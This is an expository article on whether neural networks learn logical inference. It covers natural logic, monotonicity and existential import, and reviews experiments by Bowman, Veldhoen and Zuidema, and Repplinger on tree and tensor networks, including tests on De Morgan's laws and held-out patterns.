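# Does Probing Show That Neural Networks Perform Logical Inference?

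## What would show that a neural network has learned logical inference?

Logical inference is the step from one or more statements to another that must be true if they are. For example, "All dogs bark" and "Rex is a dog" give "Rex barks", and this holds whatever "dogs" and "bark" mean. Since 2013, researchers have tested whether neural networks can learn to make such inferences. A neural network is a program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Researchers train it by giving it examples with the right answers and gradually adjusting the parameters until its outputs match, without writing in any rules of logic.

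A network trained in this way on pairs of sentences may then label new pairs correctly almost every time. There are at least two possible explanations. The network may have learned something that functions like the meanings of "all", "some" and "not", or it may have learned patterns that give the right answers only on sentences much like those it was trained on. Most of the experiments were designed to distinguish between these explanations, but researchers have not always agreed on what evidence would be enough to do so.

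### Entailment, and the logic of "and", "or" and "not"

Sentence A entails sentence B if B is true in every situation in which A is true. "Rex is a black dog" entails "Rex is a dog", but not vice versa, because Rex might be brown. Many of the experiments use natural language inference, a task in which a system labels the relation between two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, usually as entailment, contradiction or neutral.

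The everyday version of this task is looser than the definition. A survey by AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025) illustrates the entailment label with the premise "I enjoy research work" and the hypothesis "I like reading research papers". Most readers would accept that label, but someone could enjoy research work and dislike reading papers. Researchers who want to test strict logic therefore tend to build artificial sentences, so that they can compute the right label instead of asking people for it.

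The simplest system for computing labels is propositional logic. It treats whole statements as units, written p, q and so on, and combines them with "and", "or" and "not". A truth table gives the value of each combination in every possible situation:

| p | q | not p | p and q | p or q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | true |
| false | true | true | false | true |
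| false | false | true | false | false |

The formula "p and q" is true only in the top row, where "p or q" is also true, so "p and q" entails "p or q". The converse fails because "p or q" is true in the two middle rows, where "p and q" is false. Bowman, Potts and Manning (2014), in *Recursive Neural Networks Can Learn Logical Semantics*, used this method to label pairs of formulas. They listed every assignment of true and false that satisfies each formula and compared the two lists. For example, "not (not p and not q)" and "p or q" have the same list, so they are equivalent.

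First-order logic represents the internal structure of statements, using individuals, properties, and the symbols ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is"). "All dogs bark" becomes ∀x (Dog(x) → Bark(x)), and "some dogs bark" becomes ∃x (Dog(x) ∧ Bark(x)). Truth tables no longer suffice, so researchers use automated theorem provers. Mul and Zuidema (2019), in *Siamese recurrent networks learn first-order logic reasoning and exhibit zero-shot compositional generalization*, labelled their sentence pairs with a prover called Prover9. When Prover9 found no proof in time, they used a companion program that searches for counterexamples.

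Words like "all", "some", "no" and "most" are quantifiers. Each relates two sets, which linguists call its first and second arguments. "All dogs bark" is true if the set of dogs lies inside the set of things that bark, and "some dogs bark" is true if the two sets overlap. "Most dogs bark" is true if more dogs bark than don't, a comparison of sizes that no first-order formula built from the two properties can express.

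### Monotonicity and the seven relations

Bowman (2013), in *Can recursive neural tensor networks learn logical reasoning?*, explains monotonicity with "all dogs bark". This sentence entails that all puppies bark and that all collies bark, but not that all animals bark. "All" is therefore downward monotone in its first argument, meaning that the inference holds when a more specific term replaces "dogs" but not when a more general one does. In its second argument, "all" is upward monotone, because "all dogs bark" entails the more general "all dogs make sounds" but not the more specific "all dogs bark at cars".

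Other quantifiers behave differently. "Some" is upward in both positions, and "no" is downward in both. "Most" is upward in its second position. *Cognitive Thermometers* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) gives the example that if most Seattleites like to go hiking, then most of them like to go outdoors. In its first position, "most" is neither upward nor downward, so "most dogs bark" doesn't imply that most animals bark or that most schnauzers do.

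Monotonicity is a useful test because replacing "dogs" with "animals" preserves truth after "some" but not necessarily after "all". A network that has only learned to accept more general words will therefore predictably make mistakes with "all". Two words that reverse the direction of inference can also cancel each other out. "Nobody can enter without pants" entails "nobody can enter without clothes" because "without" reverses the direction and "nobody" reverses it back.

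That last example comes from MacCartney and Manning (2009), in *An extended model of natural logic*. Natural logic is a system that computes inferences by editing sentences directly, without translating them into formulas. Their version replaces the three usual labels with seven, and the early experiments on neural networks took over all seven. The list follows from a small piece of set theory. Two sets x and y inside a universe U divide it into four regions: things in both, things in x only, things in y only, and things in neither. Each region is either empty or not, which makes 16 cases. Nine of them require x or y to be empty or to contain everything. MacCartney and Manning's model drops those nine, and the rest are these:

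| Relation | Definition | Example (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | x = y | couch, sofa |
| Forward entailment | x ⊂ y | crow, bird |
| Reverse entailment | x ⊃ y | European, French |
| Negation | x ∩ y = ∅ and x ∪ y = U | human, nonhuman |
| Alternation | x ∩ y = ∅ and x ∪ y ≠ U | cat, dog |
| Cover | x ∩ y ≠ ∅ and x ∪ y = U | animal, nonhuman |
| Independence | all other cases | hungry, hippo |

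Whole sentences fit the same scheme if we treat a sentence as the set of possible situations in which it is true. "All dogs bark" and "no dogs bark" are related by alternation, because they cannot both be true but can both be false. "Some dogs bark" and "no dogs bark" are related by negation, because exactly one of them must be true. The three familiar labels group the seven relations. Equivalence and forward entailment count as entailment, negation and alternation count as contradiction, and the remaining relations count as neutral.

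A proof in this system is a chain of edits. To get from "Stimpy is a cat" to "Stimpy is not a poodle", MacCartney and Manning first replace "cat" with "dog", which gives alternation, meaning that the two sentences cannot both be true. They then insert "not", which gives negation. Since "Stimpy is a cat" excludes "Stimpy is a dog", it entails "Stimpy is not a dog". Finally, they replace "dog" with the more specific "poodle". This preserves truth under "not", so "Stimpy is a cat" entails "Stimpy is not a poodle". The method is weaker than first-order logic and cannot, for instance, establish that "all dogs bark" is equivalent to "no dogs don't bark".

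### When "all" implies "some"

Natural logic leaves out empty sets, which changes which inferences are correct. In contemporary logic, "all unicorns have horns" does not entail "some unicorns have horns". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Square of Opposition* explains that because there are no unicorns, nothing violates the first sentence and nothing makes the second one true. But Aristotle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers*, accepted the argument from "all A are B" and "all B are C" to "some A are C", which works only if there are As. Logicians call the assumption that such sets are not empty existential import.

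Existential import, the assumption that the groups named in an argument have members, matters most for syllogisms. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, each of the form "All A are B", "No A are B", "Some A are B" or "Some A are not B". Of the 256 possible forms of syllogism, *Categorical Syllogisms Revisited* (2024) counts 24 as valid, nine of which need existential import. It found that nearly all earlier data sets had relied on this assumption without stating it.

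Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Syllogistic Probe*, gave language models instances of the 24 forms and scored the same answers by both traditional and modern logic. OpenAI's GPT-5, in its August 2025 version, scored 100% by modern logic and 62.5% by traditional logic, because it accepted the 15 forms that are valid under both and rejected the other nine. A very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, had the reverse scores on the English questions. Every form in the set is valid by traditional logic, so a program that always answered "valid" would get the same scores as Qwen3-0.6B. Zang and colleagues describe a shift from traditional to modern logic as models grow, but for the smallest models their design cannot distinguish traditional logic from a habit of answering "valid".

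Data sets that look alike can therefore differ on which inferences are correct. In Bowman's data, "all puppies bark" entails "some puppies bark". The axioms that Mul and Zuidema gave their prover do not state that any noun applies to anything, so in their data "all" does not by itself entail "some". *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry to a contest whose rules assume existential import. Prover9 does not assume it, so the team had to generate and add the missing "some" statements. Researchers can use either convention if they choose one and state it, as *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) does for its syllogisms. Otherwise, a network that reasons perfectly under one convention will appear to make errors when it is scored under the other.

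### From sentences to vectors to a label

A network computes with numbers, so the first step is to replace each word with a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with everything else. The network then combines the word vectors into one vector for the whole sentence. In the simplest design of Bowman and colleagues, a single learned function merges two vectors into one:

y = tanh(M[l; r] + b)

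Here [l; r] is the left and right vectors joined end to end, M is a learned matrix, b is a learned vector, and tanh maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. For "all dogs bark", the function merges "all" with "dogs" and then merges the result with "bark". The second sentence of the pair goes through the same function. A comparison layer combines the two sentence vectors into another vector, and a final layer uses that vector to compute a probability for each of the seven relations. The most probable relation is the network's answer. If it is wrong, the training procedure works backwards through the calculation and shifts each parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error.

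This is called a tree-shaped network because the merges follow the grammatical tree of the sentence. The researcher supplies the tree, which helps a good deal because the network doesn't have to learn which word "not" belongs with. A recurrent network is given no tree and processes the words from left to right, updating a single vector as it goes. The more capable variants, LSTM and GRU, have learned gates that control how much of the old vector is kept at each update.

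Transformers, the design behind today's language models, process all the words together. Each layer updates every word's vector by mixing in information from the other words, using weights that the network calculates from the words themselves. A language model also has no separate comparison layer. It takes the premise, the hypothesis and the question as one text and produces its answer as more text. Its training data are so large that an outsider can rarely be sure whether a supposedly new kind of problem was absent from them, a difficulty that the small networks of the 2010s did not have.

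### Two things called probing

Researchers use the word "probing" for two activities. Behavioural probing means choosing inputs carefully and looking at the answers. *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema, 2025) uses the word in this sense, as do the makers of diagnostic data sets. AL Jallad and colleagues distinguish these data sets from ordinary test sets in their survey. A diagnostic data set is meant to find the specific phenomena on which a system fails, and the overall score matters little. The oldest example in the survey is FraCaS, a 1996 suite of 346 problems on topics including quantifiers, negation and monotonicity.

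A probing classifier is a small model trained on another network's activations, the numbers that network computes as it processes a sentence. For example, researchers might record the activations for each word and train the small model to predict whether the word is in an upward or a downward position. If the predictions are good, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and check whether the network's answer changes.

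A network could thus pass one kind of probing and fail the other. It might encode monotonicity clearly without that information ever affecting its answers, or it might answer every question correctly even though a small classifier can't detect monotonicity in its internal representations.

### What the training data leave out

A test of learning needs examples that were not in training. The standard way to get them is to shuffle the examples, train on most of them and test on the rest. This random split is a weak test for logic, as Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) showed in *Can neural networks learn logical reasoning?* They used the artificial language of Bowman, Potts and Manning, which has only 800 sentences, built from ten quantifiers, five nouns, four verbs and an optional "not" before each noun and verb. After a random split, most pairs of sentences in the test set have a closely related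 pair in the training set.

The correct label for the test pair "all turtles walk" and "some reptiles move" is forward entailment. If the training set contained "all warthogs walk" and "some mammals move" with the same label, a network that has learned that turtles are to reptiles as warthogs are to mammals can reuse the stored answer. It need not represent anything about "all" or "some" except that this arrangement gets this label. Veldhoen and Zuidema call this kind of success local generalisation, in which a network applies a known pattern to new words.

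Global generalisation means applying the meaning of a logical word in patterns that were not in training. For example, if all turtles walk, then some turtles walk (given that there are turtles). "Some" is upward in both positions, so either term can be replaced with a more general one, and it follows that some reptiles walk and that some reptiles move. To test for this, one could delete every training pair that has "all" on one side and "some" on the other. The remaining data still determine the answer, because other pairs show that "all" excludes "no" and that "no" is the exact negation of "some", and whatever excludes the negation of a sentence entails the sentence. A network that still labels the pair "all turtles walk" and "some reptiles move" correctly did not get the answer from a similar training pair.

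Bowman ran held-out pattern tests of varying strictness as early as 2013. The data had about 200 small sets, each with one reasoning pattern and varying nouns. One target was the relation between "most x bark" and "no x bark". The mildest test removed only that set from training and kept sets with the same pattern but a different second term, such as "European" in place of "bark". A stricter test removed the pattern for every second term. The strictest removed every example that paired "most" with "no", negated or not.

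Researchers can also hold out other things. Bowman and colleagues trained networks on formulas with up to four logical operators and tested them on formulas with up to twelve. Mul and Zuidema held out sentence lengths and individual words, and they use the term zero-shot generalisation for correct answers on a type of example that was not in the network's training data. In current work on language models, *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* divides 256 syllogistic forms into 128 for training, 64 for development and 64 for testing. It keeps all four wordings of a form in the same set, so that no test form appears in training under another wording.

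A test can also be too strict. If it deletes too much, even an ideal reasoner could not recover the answer from what remains, so failure shows nothing about the network. One of the main disputes in this literature has been how much a test can delete before this happens.

### Three readings of "genuine inference"

In its weakest sense, "genuine inference" means giving correct answers on every instance of a logical form. A network that accepts "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C" for every choice of terms, whether familiar, absurd or invented, has mastered that form in this sense. Behavioural tests with new vocabulary test this directly, but they only sample the instances, so a high score supports the claim without proving it. One systematic class of errors is enough to refute it. High accuracy on a random split is weaker evidence than it appears, because the test set usually contains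 the same words as the training set. It is weaker still for a small language like the one above, whose 800 sentences form 640,000 ordered pairs, because a lookup table could store the label of every pair.

A more demanding criterion is that the network can use logical words systematically in new combinations. The standard illustration, from Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017), is that someone who knows "twice" and "again" and then learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice and then dax again". In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks, as associative devices, could not account for this ability. In logic, a learner with this ability who has met "not" and "or" only separately would handle "not (p or q)" correctly the first time. The relevant evidence comes from tests on patterns held out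 of training, whose results differ from those on random splits. Langedijk and colleagues found that all three architectures they trained did well on familiar kinds of formulas but had trouble with unseen patterns, especially with negation. Vargas-Guzman, Szymanik and Malicki (2024) likewise report that networks captured elementary aspects of logical words but generalised the reasoning only to a limited degree.

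On the third reading, the internal process that produces the network's answers must track the logical structure of the sentences. Behaviour is only indirect evidence for this, because different processes can produce the same answers. For example, a program that checks every row of a truth table and one that applies rules of proof will agree about every pair of propositional formulas, even though their internal processes have almost nothing in common. Anyone who claims that a network tracks logical structure therefore has to say which structure, and where in the network it should appear. Probing classifiers can show that the relevant information is present, but interventions are stronger evidence because they test whether the answer depends on it.

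Success on one reading does not guarantee success on another. A network with a sound internal procedure might still lose accuracy on long formulas, much as a person who understands long multiplication makes mistakes on twelve-digit numbers, and so satisfy the third reading but fail the first. The third reading may also be an unfair demand, since people credit each other with reasoning based on what they say, without inspecting neurons. But people share broadly similar brains and upbringings, which gives some grounds for expecting a person who handles ten arguments well to handle the eleventh. Those grounds are missing for a network, and examining its internals is one way to make up for that.

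## Did the tree-shaped networks of 2013 to 2015 learn logic?

The first researchers to train tree-shaped networks on logic reported success. Bowman concluded that a network's vectors captured some of the underlying logic and did more than help it memorise fixed patterns. Bowman, Potts and Manning then reported test scores above 99% on sentences with quantifiers. In 2017 Veldhoen and Zuidema trained the same kind of network on the same data and got about the same scores, but drew a much weaker conclusion from them.

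### Two hundred patterns of reasoning

Bowman built about 12,000 pairs of short sentences from 41 nouns, adjectives and verbs, six quantifiers and "not". He left out tense and agreement ("some puppy French") and supplied the tree for each sentence, so that a wrong answer would point to a problem with inference rather than parsing. The pairs were grouped into roughly 200 patterns, and all the pairs in a pattern had the same label.

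Bowman gave the network no list of word meanings, so it could learn that dogs are animals only from pairs such as "some dog bark" and "some animal bark", where the label implies the relation. He trained it on 85% of each set and tested it on the rest, and it labelled every test pair correctly. It had therefore learned how the words relate to each other and could apply a familiar pattern to a new word.

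The held-out pattern tests asked for more. Bowman chose three target sets and removed progressively more of the related data from training:

| Target set | Only this set removed | Pattern removed for every second term | Every pairing of the two quantifiers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "most x bark", "no x bark" (alternation) | 100% | 100% | 93.6% |
| "two x bark", "all x bark" (independence) | 0% | 100% | 94.7% |
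| "some x bark", "no x bark" (negation) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Five of the nine scores are high, which Bowman took as a sign that the network can basically learn meanings that support inference. But all the pairs in a set share one pattern and one label, so the network tends to get the whole set right or wrong. A score of 100% is therefore closer to one success than to dozens. The scores are also erratic. The network failed on "two" and "all" when Bowman removed a single set, but passed with more sets removed. Bowman attributed the inconsistency to the training procedure, which had room for improvement.

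When Bowman removed the "most" and "no" pattern for every second term, the network scored 100% on the sentences with "bark" but only 36.8% on all the removed sets together, so it was mostly wrong with other second terms. This is troubling because a learner that understood "most" and "no" would have no reason to treat "bark" differently from another second term, such as "European".

On "some" and "no", the network nearly always made the same mistake. "Some dogs bark" and "no dogs bark" are exact negations, but the network chose alternation, meaning that they can't both be true but might both be false. It did so every time in the two milder tests and 84% of the time in the strictest. Bowman's explanation is that once every pairing of "some" with "no" is removed, natural logic can derive only the weaker relation from what remains, by way of "most". For example, "most dogs bark" entails "some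 dogs bark" and excludes "no dogs bark".

This explanation has two weaknesses. First, the chain through "most" doesn't establish alternation. For example, "dog" entails "animal" and excludes "cat", but "animal" doesn't exclude "cat". Second, the explanation can't account for the network's failure on the mildest test. The training data for that test still contained the same pattern with other second terms, correctly labelled as negation, so the network only had to carry the pattern over from one predicate to another.

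### Adding and multiplying word vectors

Bowman and colleagues compared two ways of merging a pair of vectors. The plain tree network uses the function tanh(M[l; r] + b), in which the left word contributes the same amount to the sum inside the tanh whatever the right word is. This suits logical words poorly, because "not" changes the meaning of the word that follows it.

The tensor tree network adds a second term:

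y = tanh(M[l; r] + b) + tanh(lᵀTr)

Here T is a stack of matrices, one for each number in the output. The matrix for output i multiplies every number in the left vector by every number in the right one and adds up the products with learned weights, giving Σ lⱼ Tᵢⱼₖ rₖ. When the left vector is the one for "not", T reduces to a single matrix that transforms the next word's vector. In effect, "not" becomes a function that takes another word as its input. For vectors of 25 numbers, T has 15,625 learned entries, compared with 1,250 in M. Bowman's 2013 network already used this kind of tensor.

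### Three artificial tasks

The first task used names of sets instead of sentences. Bowman and colleagues named 80 sets drawn from a universe of seven things and worked out which of the seven relations holds between each pair of names. They trained the networks on half of the 6,400 resulting statements. From the other half, they removed the statements that don't follow from the training half, which left 2,960 for testing.

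Each test item therefore required at least one step of reasoning. For example, the training data included the facts that sets 6 and 28 overlap and together cover everything, and that set 24 is exactly what lies outside set 28, so set 24 must lie inside set 6. The tensor network predicted this correctly, while the plain one predicted that the two sets were independent. Overall, the tensor network scored 99.6% and the plain one 94.0%. Always answering "independence" would have scored 53.8%.

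An earlier run of the same task shows how much of such a score could come from good guessing. *Learning Distributed Word Representations for Natural Logic Reasoning* (Bowman, Potts and Manning, 2014) also scored the networks on test statements that can't be derived from the training data. The tensor network got 98.1% of the derivable statements right and 87.7% of the others, while the plain network got 84.8% and 68.7%. A network can do well on statements that can't be derived because partial information often rules out some of the seven labels and independence is a common answer. The tensor network's ten-point gap between the two kinds of statement is better evidence of inference than its 98.1% score.

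The second task used propositional formulas with six variables and up to twelve operators. Bowman and colleagues trained on about 60,000 pairs with no more than four operators per formula, and tested on 21,000 pairs of all sizes. They excluded formulas that are always true or always false, and let each pair use at most four of the six variables, because otherwise nearly every pair would have been independent. On new formulas of up to four operators, the plain network scored above 98% and the tensor network above 99%. A third network, which added up the vectors of the symbols, did badly throughout, reaching only 66.6% even on its training data. We'd expect this, because "not p and q" and "p and not q" contain the same symbols but mean different things.

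On formulas with more than four operators, both tree networks became gradually less accurate as the formulas grew. Bowman and colleagues describe what the networks had learned as accurate but lossy. If a network had learned "and", "or" and "not" exactly, the size of the formula would not matter, but small errors in an approximate version build up with each merge. On the largest formulas, the tensor network was still right most of the time for every relation except equivalence, which had only one example.

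The tensor network did better than the plain one on short formulas, but its score fell faster as formulas grew longer. Bowman and colleagues suspect that it had learned to interpret many particular small trees directly, and so relied less on a general rule for combining parts.

The third task is the one that Veldhoen and Zuidema later took up. It used the artificial language of 800 sentences, and the results were as follows:

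| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most frequent label | 35.4% | 35.4% |
| Sum of word vectors | 96.9% | 93.9% |
| Plain tree | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Tensor tree | 100% | 99.7% |

Bowman and colleagues found no pattern in the few errors the tree networks made, and they got different errors whenever they restarted training. They therefore saw no fundamental obstacle to a perfect score.

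The network in the second row of the table adds up word vectors, so it cannot distinguish "all not turtles walk" from "all turtles not walk", which contain the same four words. In 58.8% of the examples, at least one sentence has a single "not", so this network often cannot tell which word is negated. It still scored 93.9%, which left only about six percentage points to gain by combining words in the right order. The sentences are so uniform that word order carries little other information. A score of 99% on this task is therefore weak evidence that a network composes meanings. The propositional task is a better test, because the summing network failed badly on it.

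Results on ordinary sentences were similar. On SICK, a set of about 10,000 human-labeled pairs of everyday sentences, the tensor network scored 76.9%, the plain tree 74.9% and the summing network 73.4%. The best entry in the original SICK competition scored 84.6%. In a small sample of pairs that differed only by a negation, such as a girl playing the violin and no girl playing the violin, both tree networks were right every time and the summing network 96% of the time. When two captions are otherwise alike, the word "no" in one of them is enough to predict contradiction. This is a shortcut, a statistical cue that gives the right answer without the inference the test is meant to measure.

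### Looking at 800 sentence vectors

Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know how their networks encoded the logic. Sara Veldhoen took up that question in a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam. According to a notice from the university's logic institute, ILLC's *30 October 2015, Master of AI defense, Sara Veldhoen* (2015), the thesis's main message is that researchers have to be very careful in drawing conclusions from the vectors such networks produce.

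Veldhoen and Zuidema first repeated the quantifier experiment with the plain tree network and the original data. Their network reached 100% on the training set and between 98.9% and 99.5% on held-out pairs, depending on the split. They then computed the vectors of all 800 possible sentences. Each vector has 25 numbers, too many to plot, so they projected the vectors onto a plane with two standard methods, principal component analysis and t-SNE. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the vectors vary most, while t-SNE is designed to keep similar vectors close together.

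The sentences were grouped mainly by quantifier. Sentences with "two" largely overlapped with sentences with "three", as expected, since the two words support nearly the same inferences. Within a group, negating the verb often had a regular effect. It shifted the points for "some" sentences by a fixed amount and reflected the points for "not most" sentences. This kind of regularity lets a network handle a negated verb in a sentence it wasn't trained on. But it held only within a group, since different groups represented the same "not" with different operations.

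Veldhoen and Zuidema next asked whether each logical relation has its own geometry. For 6,818 sentence pairs, they subtracted one sentence's vector from the other's and plotted the differences. If the network represented entailment as a similar difference between vectors in every case, the entailing pairs should form one cluster. The plot showed several clusters, but no relation formed a single cluster. They hypothesized that each cluster corresponds to one reasoning pattern, such as pairs of the form "all x V" and "some y V".

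This evidence is suggestive at best, and Veldhoen and Zuidema themselves call it difficult to interpret. The comparison layer is non-linear, so it could recognise a relation that doesn't look like one step in a flat projection. More basically, even an ideal representation of entailment need not produce a single cluster. Suppose there are three possible situations and a sentence's vector lists whether it is true in each. Then (1, 0, 0) entails (1, 1, 0), with a difference of (0, 1, 0), and (0, 0, 1) entails (1, 0, 1), with a difference of (1, 0, 0), so the two steps point in different directions.

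In this ideal representation, two equivalent sentences have exactly the same vector, however different their words. A network that had learned what its sentences mean might not give them identical vectors, but we could reasonably expect it to put them close together. Veldhoen and Zuidema needed equivalent sentences with different words to check this, and Bowman's data had none because of the logic that produced the labels.

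### Why natural logic cannot derive "no hippos don't bark"

"All hippos bark" and "no hippos not bark" (in ordinary English, "no hippos don't bark") are equivalent. Each is true exactly when there isn't a single hippo that fails to bark. This is one of De Morgan's laws for quantifiers, and it is easy to prove in first-order logic. To compare the two sentences in the calculus of MacCartney and Manning, we have to turn one into the other by single edits and combine the relations along the way. Two edits are enough:

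| Edit | Result | Relation to the previous sentence | Relation to "all hippos bark" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | all hippos bark | | |
| replace "all" with "no" | no hippos bark | alternation | alternation |
| insert "not" | no hippos not bark | alternation | any of five relations |

The first edit gives alternation, the same relation as between "all dogs bark" and "no dogs bark".

The second edit replaces "bark" with "not bark". On their own these are exact negations, but here the verb is under "no". The calculus has a table that shows how each quantifier changes a relation between the words inside it, and "no" weakens negation to alternation. This is correct because "no hippos bark" and "no hippos not bark" cannot both be true, but both are false if some hippos bark and others don't.

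The calculus must now join the two steps. It has established that the first sentence excludes the middle one and that the middle one excludes the last. This says very little about the first and the last. "Cat" excludes "dog", and "dog" excludes "cat", "Siamese cat" and "horse" alike. So two terms that both exclude a third may be equivalent, one may contain the other, they may exclude each other, or they may be independent. The only relations ruled out are negation and cover, because both would require the two terms to take in everything, and dogs lie outside both. (Veldhoen and Zuidema's table lists negation in place of alternation among the five possibilities, which looks like a slip and doesn't affect their argument.)

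Making the edits in the other order doesn't help. Inserting "not" first gives "all hippos not bark", which excludes "all hippos bark". Replacing "all" with "no" then gives another alternation, so the join is the same as before. At each step the calculus keeps only the name of a relation, so it loses the fact that the same hippos and the same barking appear at both ends of the chain.

MacCartney (2009), in *Natural Language Inference*, works through a companion law, that "not all birds fly" is equivalent to "some birds do not fly". This takes three edits:

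1. Deleting "not" gives "all birds fly", the exact negation of the starting sentence.
2. Replacing "all" with "some" gives "some birds fly". Joined with the first step, this yields cover, meaning that at least one of "not all birds fly" and "some birds fly" must be true, and both can be.
3. Inserting "not" before "fly" gives another cover relation, and two covers in a row leave five possibilities open.

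The three edits have six possible orders, all of which lead to the same uninformative result. MacCartney notes that one could treat the change of quantifier and the insertion of "not" as a single edit with its own relation, but rejects this as ad hoc.

### The 160 missing pairs

Bowman and colleagues included only sentence pairs to which the calculus assigns a definite relation. This excluded instances of De Morgan's laws from both the training and the test data, and the only pairs labelled "equivalent" were pairs of identical sentences. The gap gave Veldhoen and Zuidema a class of correct inferences for which no training pair could serve as a template.

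They used four laws:

- "all N V" and "no N not V"
- "all N not V" and "no N V"
- "not all N V" and "some N not V"
- "not all N not V" and "some N V"

With five nouns and four verbs, each law has 20 instances. Taking every pair in both orders gives 160 test pairs.

The trained networks did not label these pairs above chance as equivalent, or as entailments in either direction, although equivalent sentences entail each other. The vectors for equivalent sentences were also not close together. Each of the four laws had its own approximate shift from the first sentence's vector to the second's, and the shift was much the same for every noun and verb.

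The network appears to have treated the pair "all turtles walk" and "no turtles not walk" much like the pair "all reptiles move" and "no reptiles not move", without treating the sentences in either pair as equivalent. It generalised over nouns and verbs, but Veldhoen and Zuidema found no sign that it generalised over quantifiers. They suggest that it had learned the relation between each pair of quantifiers separately.

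A network that had learned the meaning of "all" would also have learned that "all X Y" entails "all V W" whenever V entails X and Y entails W. That is, "all" is downward monotone in its first argument and upward monotone in its second (Veldhoen and Zuidema's conclusion reverses these directions). The network would also have learned that "all" is stronger than "some", so whatever follows from "some turtles walk" also follows from "all turtles walk". But a network could score high on a random split without learning any of this, by learning a long list of separate facts about pairs of quantifiers.

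One detail of the original experiment makes the list-of-facts explanation slightly less plausible. Bowman and colleagues say that they divided the sentences, not the pairs, between training and testing. If so, no test sentence appeared in training, and the network could not have labelled a pair by recalling the same pair in reverse order. It could still have relied on a pair with the same quantifiers and different nouns, and Veldhoen and Zuidema's argument depends mainly on near neighbours of this kind.

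The 2017 failure on the 160 pairs shows that the plain network did not learn De Morgan's laws from training data that contained no examples of them. Researchers disagree about whether it should have been expected to, since "equivalent" had only ever been the label for identical sentences. The failure doesn't show that tree-shaped networks are unable to represent these laws. Bowman's 2013 data included a set in which "all x bark" is equivalent to "no x not bark", and that year's tensor network labelled every test pair from it correctly when the data was split randomly into training and test pairs.

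### A second look with the tensor network

That last objection comes from Michael Repplinger. In his master's thesis under Zuidema, *Understanding Generalization* (2017), he ran the De Morgan test on both kinds of network and changed the scoring. The training data had tied the label "equivalent" to identical sentences, so he counted entailment in either direction as correct. With two of the seven labels accepted, random guessing would score about 29%.

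The plain network scored 28%. The tensor network scored 100%. Neither gave any real weight to "equivalent".

Repplinger also made the task harder by breaking up symbols such as "not all". In the original data, "not all" was a single symbol with no connection to "all". In the new version, the same "not" occurred before quantifiers, nouns and verbs. This changed little on an ordinary random split, where the plain network scored 97.7% and the tensor network 99.9%. On the 160 De Morgan pairs, however, the tensor network still chose entailment 96% of the time, and the plain network never did. Of the experiments in this group, this one shows most clearly how little a random split reveals.

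The vectors of the two networks differed too. In the tensor network, a single flat surface separated the sentences with plain quantifiers from those with negated ones. Repplinger found nothing comparable in the plain network, where the sentences formed local clusters organised by noun, much as Veldhoen and Zuidema had observed. Repplinger suggests that the difference arises because T, in the tensor network's formula, turns the vector for "not" into a matrix, so the network can learn one operation for negation and use it everywhere. Even in the tensor network, the separation was clearest for quantifiers. Each negated verb was separate from its plain form, but Repplinger found no single representation of negation that covered all the verbs.

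A further experiment partly supports this account. Repplinger replaced the full tensor with a much smaller term that multiplies only matching positions in the two vectors. The new network learned the ordinary task faster than the others but did about as badly as the plain one on the De Morgan pairs, so this kind of multiplication is evidently not enough. The full tensor may have succeeded because it can turn a word into an operation, or because it is larger. By the dimensions Repplinger gives, the tensor network in this comparison had roughly eight times as many parameters as the plain one.

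There is some reason to take the tensor network's success seriously. Independence, cover and alternation made up about 70% of the training examples, so a network that defaulted to common labels for unfamiliar pairs would not have answered "entailment". The plain network did tend towards cover and alternation. The tensor network's perfect score on the ordinary test also rules out a general tendency to answer "entailment".

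But all 160 pairs had the same correct answer. The tensor network might have recognised that the sentences agree in meaning, or it might have tended to answer "entailment" for any unfamiliar combination of a quantifier with "not". On average, it put 76% of its weight on reverse entailment and 21% on forward entailment, even though each pair appeared in both orders and the two directions were equally correct. Separating these explanations would require unfamiliar pairs built from the same quantifiers and negations, with correct labels that differ from pair to pair.

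## When is it fair to test a network on a pattern it never saw?

Veldhoen and Zuidema's network failed on De Morgan's laws after training on data in which only identical sentences were labelled "equivalent". It may have reasoned badly, or the training data may have left the answer open. A smaller case shows the difficulty. Suppose a learner has to work out the meaning of an unknown connective from the first three rows of this table, and the test is the fourth:

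| p | q | Value given in training | Inclusive "or" | Exclusive "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | true | true | true |
| false | true | true | true | true |
| false | false | false | false | false |
| true | true | (test) | true | false |

Both rules fit all the training data, so the data don't determine which one the learner should adopt. English speakers also use "or" in both ways. A learner that answers "false" on the test has settled on a different rule from the one the tester had in mind, but it hasn't made an error of reasoning.

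Better training doesn't remove the problem. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that when test inputs differ systematically from training inputs, training error alone cannot separate the intended solution from the alternatives. Favouring one solution requires some further preference, called an inductive bias. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of this debate, argues that a learner without any bias should rarely or never generalise in the way these tests require. A failure on a held-out pattern may therefore show only that the network's biases differ from the tester's.

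### Sentences with two quantifiers

Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, who turned this worry into a definition, began with a harder language than Bowman's. *Stress-Testing Neural Models of Natural Language Inference with Multiply-Quantified Sentences* (2018) uses sentences like "every tall kid happily kicks every rock". The subject and the object each have a quantifier ("every", "not every", "some" or "no"), while the adjectives, the adverb and "does not" are optional. Each of the six positions for ordinary words has its own list of 100 words. The grammar allows more than 10²⁶ pairs of sentences, far too many for a network to memorise.

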